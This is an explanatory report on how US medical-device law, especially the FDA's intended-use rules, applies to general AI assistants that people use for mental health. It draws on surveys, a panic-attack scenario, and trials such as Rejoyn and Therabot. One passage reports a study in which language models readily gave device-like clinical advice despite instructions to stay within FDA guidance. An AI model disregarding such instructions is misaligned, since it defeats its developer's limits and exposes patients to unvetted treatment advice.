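# Regulating general-purpose AI models that people use for mental health care

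## How people use general assistants for mental health

A general assistant is a chatbot that a company builds on a general-purpose AI model and offers for many tasks. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers do not sell them as treatment for any illness, yet many people discuss depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts with them. Whether medical product law applies depends mostly on what the maker says the product is for. A company that sells an app of exercises as a treatment for panic disorder must therefore satisfy a medical device regulator, while one whose general assistant teaches the same exercises to the same patient may not have to. State limits on AI therapy, safety duties for chatbots and liability for harm might still apply to the assistant, but each covers only part of the problem.

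Suppose a woman has been having panic attacks. One evening, with her heart racing, she asks the assistant she uses for work emails for a breathing exercise, and it gives her one like those in self-help books. Over the next few weeks, she asks it to take her through cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that teaches patients to test frightening thoughts and gradually face feared situations. The assistant sets her homework, such as taking a bus ride, then asks how it went and adjusts the next step. Then she asks whether she can stop taking sertraline, the antidepressant her doctor prescribed for the attacks, because she sleeps badly on it.

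The product stayed the same throughout. She never signed up for therapy, and the company never claimed to her that its assistant treats panic disorder. But her requests went from general self-help to something close to a course of treatment, and then to a decision that a prescriber would normally make.

### What else she could have used

Firms design or market mental health chatbots for emotional support or therapy. Woebot delivered CBT material to young adults in a randomised trial, and Wysa combines conversation with structured exercises (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026). Makers of these apps typically claim only that they help people cope with stress or low mood. Makers of digital therapeutics claim that their software treats a diagnosed condition, and regulators oversee it as a medical device. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a continuing social or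 emotional relationship with an artificial character. Their makers mainly promise company, and each statute on companion chatbots defines them differently.

Developers promise that general assistants will be useful for a wide range of tasks, but they may expressly disclaim use for mental health support. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) states that Claude is not designed for emotional support and connection.

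These types sort products by what firms offer, but papers don't always classify the same product the same way. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with Woebot, as an app whose maker explicitly markets it for mental health support. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) groups it with ChatGPT, as a general-purpose platform not explicitly designed for mental health. The type of use can also change during a conversation. Anthropic found that long coaching or counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship, though the person had come for something else.

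### How many people do this

The most useful national figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% of adults ever use an AI chatbot, and that a fifth of those users, or 10% of all adults, ever turn to one "for emotional support or advice". Fewer adults (4%) used one for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that the rate of use for emotional support in that age group is double the rate among all adults.

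KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had sought information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool in the past year. The uses they described look much like the panic attack case. Eleven per cent of adults had asked for advice or coping skills, 10% had wanted to understand and compare treatments, and 9% had talked through personal worries as if with a companion. Neither poll reports how many people ask about stopping a medicine, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists medication dosage among the high-stakes questions people ask Claude.

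The practice is more common among young people and seems to be growing. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They asked whether respondents had ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In response, 19.2% said they had, equivalent to about 8 million people nationally, and more than two in five of those users did so at least monthly. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) put the share at about one in eight for 2024. The question's wording changed slightly between the surveys, which may account for part of the rise.

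In a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. A bad answer would probably do the most damage in that group.

General assistants very likely account for most of this use, but their share is harder to estimate because the surveys mostly cover chatbots as a class. McBain and colleagues, for instance, included Character.AI among their examples. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 354 people who get emotional support from generative AI. Of these, 74.3% used ChatGPT for it, 19.5%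 used Gemini and 7.9% used Microsoft Copilot.

Developers can also count conversations instead of asking people. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. They analysed 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. (OpenAI's separate estimates of users who show suicidal intent measure something narrower.)

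Anthropic used automated tools to search about 4.5 million Claude conversations for "affective" ones, in which people seek interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay because of an emotional or psychological need. These made up 2.9% of the total. The category is both broader and narrower than mental health care. It includes people who want help with a career move, and some of its counselling conversations come from professionals drafting clinical documents. It excludes people who worked through distress by asking for a story or a poem, because Anthropic removed writing tasks before counting.

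### Why the estimates differ

A poll finding that one adult in six uses assistants for mental health is compatible with a log study finding that one message in fifty is about it. If someone sends an assistant 200 messages in a week, four of them during a panic attack and the rest about spreadsheets and recipes, only 2% of their messages concern mental health, but a survey would still count them as a user. The share of messages better shows what an assistant is mostly used for, but the share of users matters more to a regulator who wants to know how many people unsafe advice could reach. One in a hundred of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would be 7 million people.

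Estimates also depend on how surveys label the use. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) asked respondents which roles generative AI played for them. Among undergraduates, 19.8% chose emotional support and 9.7% chose therapist substitute. In a national sample, the figures were 32.9% and 29.8%. The second figure was about half the first among undergraduates but only slightly lower in the national sample, so there is no fixed ratio for estimating use as therapy from use for emotional support.

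Wording probably also explains why KFF's figure (16%) is higher than Pew's (10%). KFF asked about mental health information and Pew about emotional support, and a person who looks up the symptoms of panic disorder may not think of that as emotional support. The time frames don't explain the gap, because KFF asked only about the past year and Pew asked about any use at all, which should have made KFF's figure lower.

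Other published figures are far higher, and some conflict with other survey results. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, Pew found that only 49% of adults used chatbots for any purpose. The two results cannot both describe the whole adult population, and Pew's sample was ten times as large.

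British figures also vary widely. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief that calls for regulation, cites a figure of 37% for UK adults who have ever turned to chatbots for mental health support, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites 8% who use AI for "emotional purposes" weekly. The second figure covers only weekly use, but the gap is large enough that the samples may differ as well.

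The policy brief also repeats a well-known finding from *Harvard Business Review* that therapy and companionship are a leading use of generative AI. That analysis drew on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people write about the uses they find worth sharing, and few would post about using AI to reword an email. The message logs do not support the ranking.

A defensible estimate is that 10% to 16% of American adults used general assistants for mental health in early 2026, depending on whether one counts emotional support or any information about mental health. Even 10% is more than 25 million people.

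### Why people turn to them

KFF asked people who had used AI for physical or mental health why they did so. The most common major reason, given by 65%, was to get quick or immediate information or support. Thirty-six per cent said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Users under 30 were far more likely to cite the lack of a provider or an appointment than those aged 50 and over (38% against 6%). Because these answers combine physical and mental health uses, they are only a rough guide to why people use AI for mental health.

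*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 22% use chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. That is about two-thirds of the 34% who use them for any of the listed health reasons, far above KFF's 19%. But plenty of people who like a free service could afford to pay for another, and richer adults were more likely to use chatbots for health in general (48% of the upper-income group, against 28% of the lower). The evidence of unmet need is stronger for mental health. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for it, against 14% of the insured, although the uninsured are also younger and age accounts for some of that difference.

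These answers reflect a real shortage of care. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* cites figures that about 60% of mental health professionals have no room for new patients and that over 122 million Americans live in areas with too few providers. In Britain, people often use chatbots during long waits for care, according to *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*. Anthropic's 2026 study found people telling Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

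When users talk about privacy, they seem to mean privacy from the people around them. Almost two-thirds of the young users McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Yet 77% of adults in KFF's poll worried about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. A teenager can have little trust in how a company handles their data and still prefer using its chatbot to talking to a parent.

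Many of these users have also had professional care. Young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about it (27.7%, against 19.2% overall). In the sample for *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, 61% had received mental health care at some point and 18.6% were receiving it at the time. The woman who asks about her sertraline has a doctor too, but she has her question at eleven at night, when the doctor is unlikely to be available.

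### The off-label analogy

Medicine has long dealt with products that people use for something other than their official purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, doses and patients, which are set out in its labelling. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for something else, which is called off-label use. Propranolol, for instance, is approved for high blood pressure and several other conditions, but doctors also prescribe it for stage fright. The law limits how manufacturers may promote off-label uses and leaves prescribing largely to the doctor's judgement.

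As in the panic attack case, a firm offers a product for one set of purposes, people use it for another, and the firm may know this. Whether that knowledge changes the product's intended use under the law is a separate question.

Using a general assistant for mental health differs from off-label prescribing because no regulator has approved the assistant for any condition. When a doctor prescribes propranolol for stage fright, earlier trials and years of use have already established safe doses and common side effects, and the doctor can reason from those. General assistants have no reviewed use to reason from. Anthropic writes that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance, but a developer's disclaimer is not equivalent to an approved label. A developer can write and revise its disclaimer alone, whereas the FDA must approve a drug's labelling. And because developers offer these assistants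 for almost anything, it is hard to say that a request for a breathing exercise departs from the product's purpose.

The analogy with off-label prescribing also fails because using an assistant doesn't require a clinician. Off-label prescribing is tolerable largely because a licensed person who knows the patient decides on it, follows up and answers for mistakes. The woman's doctor would know her dose, how long she has taken sertraline and what happened if she had tried to stop before. The doctor would usually reduce the dose in steps, since stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, irritability and anxiety that a patient may mistake for a relapse. The assistant has only what she types and whatever it has kept from earlier chats. A closer medical parallel might be taking an over-the-counter remedy for a complaint not listed on the packet, although the remedy at least comes with written information.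 In KFF's poll, only 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional.

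## How US device law decides what a product is for

The FDA can demand evidence that software is safe and effective before a company sells it, but only if the software is a medical device. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reproduces the definition from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The most relevant part covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Another part covers articles intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. Mental illness falls within the definition.

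Under the definition, whether an assistant that takes a woman through CBT for her panic attacks is a device depends on whether the responsible firm intends it for that kind of use. What the assistant can do and what people do with it matter only as evidence of that intention, however well it performs as a therapist and however many people use it as one. Even software intended for treatment may escape review, because section 520(o) of the Act excludes some kinds of software and the FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its rules.

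### How the FDA proves intent

The Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 801.4) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. "Objective" means that a court infers the intent from outward evidence and does not have to accept what executives say they had in mind. This evidence can include labels, advertisements, statements by the firm's representatives, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it.

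Some commenters on the rule wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of what a product is for. The FDA rejected this when it revised the rule, and its notice in the Federal Register (2021) cites decades of court decisions. In one case, sellers of nitrous oxide balloons outside a rock concert didn't need a label to tell buyers what the gas was for, because it was clear from the setting. In another, a manufacturer denied that it meant its latex gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them purely for medical use, and the court held that the gloves were devices. Courts have also declined to take the words "not for human consumption" on synthetic marijuana at face value. A disclaimer is therefore only one piece of evidence, and a weak one when all the other evidence contradicts it.

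These precedents don't fit a general assistant well. The glove maker's business was entirely medical, and people bought the balloons to get high, but only a small share of ChatGPT messages concern personal and emotional matters, by OpenAI's count. The FDA also accepts that claims matter more for some products than for others. Honey has no therapeutic effect, so it becomes a drug only when a seller claims that it cures something, whereas a product with a physiological effect can be a drug without any claim. Conversation is hard to classify this way because talking therapy treats panic disorder, but most conversation doesn't treat any condition.

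The FDA's broad reading of "intended" can be challenged. Four Supreme Court justices endorsed it in a dissent in 2000, noting that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed", but the majority left the question open. The law firm Sidley Austin complained in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) that the agency had replaced a test based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless" one. The FDA answered that it had followed the same approach for decades and that manufacturers had shown little difficulty understanding it.

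### What a firm knows about its users

OpenAI and Anthropic know that people bring emotional problems to their assistants, since both have published counts of such conversations. This knowledge has some legal weight because, under the regulation, objective intent can be shown by evidence that people use a product, with the firm's knowledge, for a purpose that the firm neither labels nor advertises it for.

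The 2021 amendment limited how much that knowledge counts for some firms. The older text required a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use to supply adequate labelling for it, which left companies unsure what they had to do when they learned of off-label prescribing. The FDA deleted that requirement and added a protection for makers of devices that are "approved, cleared, granted marketing authorization, or exempted from premarket notification". The agency will not conclude that such a firm intends an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that its device was "being prescribed or used by health care providers" in that way.

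A general assistant that the FDA has never reviewed doesn't qualify. It has no approval or clearance, and it isn't exempt, because the exemption applies to types of device that firms may sell without first notifying the FDA. A developer that denies its assistant is a device can hardly claim an exemption for devices. The FDA also states explicitly, in a footnote to the Federal Register notice, that its position does not extend to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use".

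The assistant also fails the condition on who uses it. The FDA defines health care providers as people licensed or otherwise authorised by a state to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally. A woman asking about her own panic attacks is not one. The condition makes sense because the FDA generally leaves off-label use to doctors, so it could hardly penalise a manufacturer for knowing about such use. When a patient consults an assistant alone, no doctor has judged that the use suits her.

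Without this protection, the developer cannot argue, as the maker of an authorised device could, that the rule prevents a finding of intent from knowledge alone. That does not automatically make the assistant a device. Known use "may" show intent, so a judge or jury could still decide that the developer merely tolerates the use rather than intending it.

### Software that Congress excluded

Congress added section 520(o) to the Act in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, to exclude some kinds of software from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), some of the exclusions cover software that helps run a health facility, keeps patient records, or stores and displays certain data. The other two, for healthy lifestyle software and for clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians make decisions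 about patients), are closer to what an assistant does for someone with panic attacks.

To fit the lifestyle exclusion, software must be for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and be unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA interprets the exclusion in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January 2026. The guidance also covers a wider group of low-risk wellness products, which the FDA does not intend to examine even if some are devices. This second policy is enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw.

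The permitted claims come close to the panic attack case. A firm may say that its product promotes relaxation or helps manage stress. It may also mention a disease if it says only that healthy choices may reduce the risk of the disease or help people live well with it. The FDA's examples include software that coaches breathing techniques, which may help people live well with migraine, and software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

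The software's behaviour may matter as well as the firm's claims. One passage in the FDA's wellness guidance excludes products whose labelling, user interface or "functionality" includes treatment guidance to inform or direct medical management. If that applies to every wellness product, an assistant that gave advice on coming off sertraline would fall outside the policy, however the firm advertised it. But the FDA probably wrote the passage with sensing products in mind, because it follows a discussion of sensors that estimate readings such as blood pressure, and it forbids references to specific diseases, which the guidance allows elsewhere.

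A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. Those questions do not suit a chatbot well, since a conversation can do harm without hazardous equipment. The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. A firm whose software delivers a course of therapy for a disorder could therefore have trouble calling it low risk.

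### Why decision support is for clinicians

The exclusion for decision support could cover software that answers a question about sertraline, if the person asking were a doctor. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It must not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
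- It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
- It must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the last two conditions. The exclusion makes sense because a trained person can reject bad advice before it reaches the patient. If software proposes that the woman stop sertraline over four weeks, her doctor can check the proposal against her dose, her history and published guidance. She would struggle to do the same, which is partly why she asked. The CITI Program, which offers training on research rules, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". That is a fair rule of thumb, but software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it meets the definition in section 201(h), and that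 depends on intent.

A chatbot might not qualify even when a doctor is the user. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that the real basis for a language model's recommendation is a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can inspect. Any explanation the model gives is only more output and may not describe how it reached the recommendation. This reading may be too strict, because a doctor can often check a recommendation about an antidepressant against a guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. The objection is stronger when the model cites a source that doesn't support its advice, because the doctor would have to read the source to notice.

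### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised both guidances on the same day, and Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the wellness guidance kept its definition of a wellness product but can now cover wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells such a wearable, arguing that measuring blood pressure was inherently medical.

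The changes to decision support mostly help companies that sell to clinicians. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still holds that such software does not qualify for the exclusion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It takes the same approach to some risk scores. It also asks developers for less detail about how their software reaches a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger wondered whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, and noted that it had not asked for public comment. Covington & Burling's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that the decision support policy had not fundamentally shifted toward deregulation, since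 many existing rules remained.

Little of this affects a patient talking to a general assistant. In *Digital Health Policy*, the law firm Foley & Lardner described the two guidances as addressing AI "chatbots", but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that neither specifically mentions AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, questions remain about how the wellness policy applies to generative AI. The decision support guidance, including the version the FDA reissued on 29 January, leaves the agency's existing policies for software that patients use in place.

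The FDA had commented on general products two months earlier, in its summary for a November 2025 meeting of outside advisers. It distinguished "widely accessible generative AI products for general purposes" from a new kind of device that people call AI therapists. It also wrote that the foundation models inside medical products "may not themselves be medical devices". It placed generative AI products on a spectrum from those outside its authority to those it most wants to oversee, but it didn't say where on that spectrum a general assistant belongs.

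### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that can draw on health records that users upload. The company said it would help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In May, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, that the chatbot was still a medical device.

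Martin and Peile start from the FDA's view that a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use, because design and known use count too. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use the new product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI still leaves out guardrails that would stop people from seeking a diagnosis, Martin and Peile treat the omission as an intentional design feature, so in their view the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. One such function is enough to give the FDA authority over the product, and they conclude that the agency should be obliged to act.

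They are right that the disclaimer is not decisive, but it is doubtful that missing guardrails show intent. In the FDA's own examples of design evidence, the maker has designed the product for a use it doesn't admit to. One firm sizes a stent for a different use from the one it states. Another sells a spacer for releasing one liquid, but makes the holes the right size for a thicker one. Failing to block a use is much weaker evidence. Search engines and medical encyclopaedias don't stop people from diagnosing themselves either, and their publishers know that people do it. If that were enough to make a product a device, search engines and encyclopaedias would be devices too, which is the sort of result Sidley Austin warns against with the word "standardless".

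The guardrail theory would also count against developers whether or not they add guardrails, since leaving them out would mean designing for diagnosis and adding them would show that the company knows people want a diagnosis. For drugs, the FDA does not treat a manufacturer's specific safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the manufacturer intends that use. It could reasonably treat a chatbot's safeguards the same way, but its statement on drugs concerned information for health care providers.

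A better argument for Martin and Peile's conclusion relies on what OpenAI built. Unlike an encyclopaedia, ChatGPT Health can take one person's records and explain what the results mean, and OpenAI put "Health" in its name. The FDA's examples of possible evidence include a device name that implies an effect on a particular organ, such as "CardioCalm". "Health" is vaguer, and OpenAI could point to the exclusion for software that displays test results. But telling a patient what an abnormal result might mean for her goes further than displaying it, and is close to helping with a diagnosis. The FDA would therefore have a plausible case against ChatGPT Health, but a much weaker one against the ordinary assistant.

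The law also makes a separate health product easier to regulate, because the FDA can assess one function of a product without reviewing all the others. The agency could treat the interpretation of medical records as a device function without reviewing help with work emails. In the panic attack case, no separate therapy function exists, because the same model writes the emails and sets the CBT homework.

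Even a strong legal case would not oblige the FDA to act, because section 520(o) expressly preserves its power to "exercise enforcement discretion as to any device subject to regulation under this Act". The risk of wrong diagnoses gives some support to the policy argument that the agency should act.

### What a model's output can prove

Testing what models produce might seem to avoid the argument about intent. The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether two popular language models could be induced to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. Both did so readily across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to stay within FDA guidance.

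The published version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), kept the main finding but described it differently in the abstract. The preprint's abstract called the output a violation of the FDA's requirements. The published abstract calls it "device-like" and describes a need for regulation "if LLMs are formally deployed for clinical use". The later wording is more accurate because the requirements apply to firms, and a model does not break them by answering a question. Output that researchers deliberately induced shows what the software can do but doesn't establish why a company sells it.

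A model's output can still be evidence of intent if it points to a choice by the developer. Suppose a company trains its model on therapy transcripts and scores each version on how well it delivers CBT. The quality of the CBT would then be evidence that the company designed the model to deliver it, and the company's records could confirm this. Sidley Austin's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) lists "internal firm documents" among the evidence that may count. A company whose logs regularly show its assistant planning treatment also knows about that use, and the 2021 protection does not cover this case.

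The instructions in Weissman and colleagues' test are also relevant to intent. A developer might tell its model not to give medical treatment advice and cite that instruction as proof that it doesn't intend the model to give any. The instruction would be some evidence of the developer's intent, but much weaker evidence if the developer's own tests showed that the model often ignored it.

A firm's intent is harder to determine when its assistant tells a user that it can treat her panic disorder. The regulation counts written statements by a firm or its "representatives" as evidence of intent. Its drafters presumably had sales staff in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot's unscripted promise as the firm's own claim. The promise would be hard to dismiss as evidence if many users received it and the firm knew about it but did not correct it.

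### One conversation under three sets of claims

Suppose first that the company sells a general assistant and makes no health claims. The woman's breathing exercise is ordinary self-help, but therapists use the graded bus rides to treat panic disorder, and her question about sertraline concerns the treatment of a disease. Neither exclusion covers the answer about sertraline, since it is not about a healthy lifestyle and she is not a health care professional. The assistant stays outside device law only because nobody has shown that the company intends it for treatment. The FDA could try to prove intent by showing that the company knows about such use, but it would probably fail, because mental health is a small share of the traffic and no feature was built for panic disorder. An internal plan to win patients away from therapy apps would make the FDA's case much stronger.

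Suppose the company sells the same model as a wellness coach that helps people relax and manage stress. The FDA's wellness policy allows the breathing exercise. But the policy covers only products whose intended uses are limited to wellness, and a course of exposure exercises for panic attacks goes beyond that. If the company wrote the course, the product's design contradicts its marketing. If the model improvised the course because the woman asked for it, the company can say it never intended this use. That defence is less convincing than it would be for a general assistant, because people with anxiety are an obvious market for a product marketed as calming. The sertraline answer creates a more serious version of the same problem, and the company would be safer if the coach sent her back to her doctor.

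If the company advertises the model as a treatment for panic disorder, that claim is enough to make it a device. The breathing exercise is now part of a regulated product, even though its wording is the same, and the company would normally need to take that product through one of the FDA's review pathways before selling it. A disclaimer in the terms of service that it is not a medical device would not change this. Authorisation to treat panic disorder with CBT would not extend to advice on stopping an antidepressant, so that answer would remain an unapproved use. The company would now have the kind of product that the 2021 protection covers, but the protection still would not apply to the woman's question, because it concerns use by health care providers and she is a patient.

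## What approval of a digital therapy requires

A company that wants to sell software as a treatment for panic disorder must prove more if the software poses a greater risk to patients. US law sorts devices into three classes by this risk. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally skip review but must still register with the FDA and report adverse events. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device at a time. Class III is for the riskiest devices.

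The FDA described three routes through review in its briefing for the November 2025 advisory meeting:

- In a 510(k) notification, the company shows that its low- to moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
- In a De Novo request, the company asks the FDA to classify a new low- to moderate-risk device that has no predicate.
- In premarket approval, the company has to demonstrate independently that a high-risk device is safe and effective.

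Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" a device only through premarket approval. It "clears" a device through a 510(k) and "grants" a De Novo request, and "authorise" covers all three routes.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type, and the first product can serve as a predicate, which makes the process easier for later companies. In 2017, the FDA granted a De Novo request for reSET, Pear Therapeutics' app for substance use disorder, and created a device type for therapy software called computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders (21 CFR 882.5801).

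### The special controls for therapy software

The regulation describes a Class II prescription device that delivers behavioural therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The company must supply clinical data that describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and show that the therapy works when the software delivers it. It must also document the software in detail, test it and analyse its hazards. The labelling must warn patients and doctors that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication. The doctor's version must also summarise the clinical testing.

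A CBT course for panic disorder could fit this category if a doctor prescribed it and kept treating the patient, but a chatbot that delivered the same course without a clinician would not. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), agency official Pamela Scott explained that the existing regulations cover non-AI therapeutics used alongside usual care. The first standalone AI therapist would therefore probably need a De Novo request. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the same meeting that the 510(k) route was inappropriate for AI mental health tools and that the FDA should require randomised trials.

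Trials of therapy software are hard to design because many people with depression or anxiety improve on a placebo. The FDA says companies therefore typically compare the product with a sham, a dummy app that matches it except for the therapy. People should spend about as long on the sham as on the real product and find it about as easy to use, so that they can't easily guess which one they have.

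### Rejoyn, from claim to label

Otsuka and Click Therapeutics obtained 510(k) clearance for Rejoyn, a smartphone app for depression, in 2024. They claimed only that it treats symptoms of major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who already take an antidepressant and are under a clinician's care. Over six weeks, patients do memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and work through short lessons based on CBT.

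The main trial randomly assigned 386 adults to use Rejoyn or a sham app with a shape-memory exercise and no therapy lessons. Everyone stayed on their antidepressant. After six weeks, depression severity scores on a 60-point scale had fallen by about nine points with Rejoyn and seven with the sham. The roughly two-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis, although some other measures favoured Rejoyn. Without a sham group, the makers could have reported a nine-point improvement, even though most of it also occurred in people whose app gave no therapy.

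The label covers only the use claimed for the product. Rejoyn is available only on prescription, as an addition to a clinician's care, and its authorisation does not cover panic disorder or people who take no antidepressant. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained to the advisory committee that the FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and Rejoyn's result partly supports that complaint. But a doctor considering Rejoyn can at least look up how much it helped, whom it helped and what it was compared with, which nobody can do for a general assistant.

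### What the FDA has authorised

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, including Rejoyn. The FDA lists products for ADHD, substance use disorders, insomnia, several depressive disorders, anxiety disorders, autism and eating disorders, and for symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome and fibromyalgia. Most need a prescription, and each is authorised for a specific condition. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices for other medical purposes, but none for mental health.

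In July 2026, the FDA reportedly cleared CT-155, an app for schizophrenia, a condition missing from the agency's earlier list. Outside mental health, the agency has begun to clear devices that contain a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that UpDoc obtained a 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a narrow function that a clinician supervises. UpDoc's device converses with the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the care, which makes it very different from an assistant that improvises a course of therapy. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in showing that such devices can be cleared.

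Some software for people with a diagnosis needs no authorisation in practice because the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. One example is an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises. That example might cover the woman's breathing exercise, but not a course of treatment or advice on medication.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that generative AI can treat mental illness comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson's team built at Dartmouth. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that the team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and on psychotherapy transcripts, but both attempts produced unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then had experts write a training set by hand, based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

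The Therabot trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. The standardised effects ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, which psychologists call moderate to large.

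These effects look much bigger than Rejoyn's, but the comparison isn't fair. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and they may even put off getting better until their turn comes. Rejoyn was compared with an app that users might have believed was the real treatment. If Therabot's trial had used a sham chatbot that was friendly and attentive but delivered no CBT, the measured effects would very likely have been smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

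Staff in the trial also monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk, so the trial tested the software together with human supervision. A company that wanted to sell Therabot would have to keep this up for all its customers or show that the chatbot was safe without it. The FDA would probably also want a larger trial with a stronger control group, a defined population of patients, longer follow-up and a plan for updating the model. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the advisers that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. That is a harsh judgement, since Therabot's randomised trial had positive results, but Therabot has not yet passed the kind of test the FDA typically expects.

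None of this evidence applies to a general-purpose assistant, because its developer did not train it on hand-written CBT dialogues and no clinicians read its conversations as they happen.

### What the route costs

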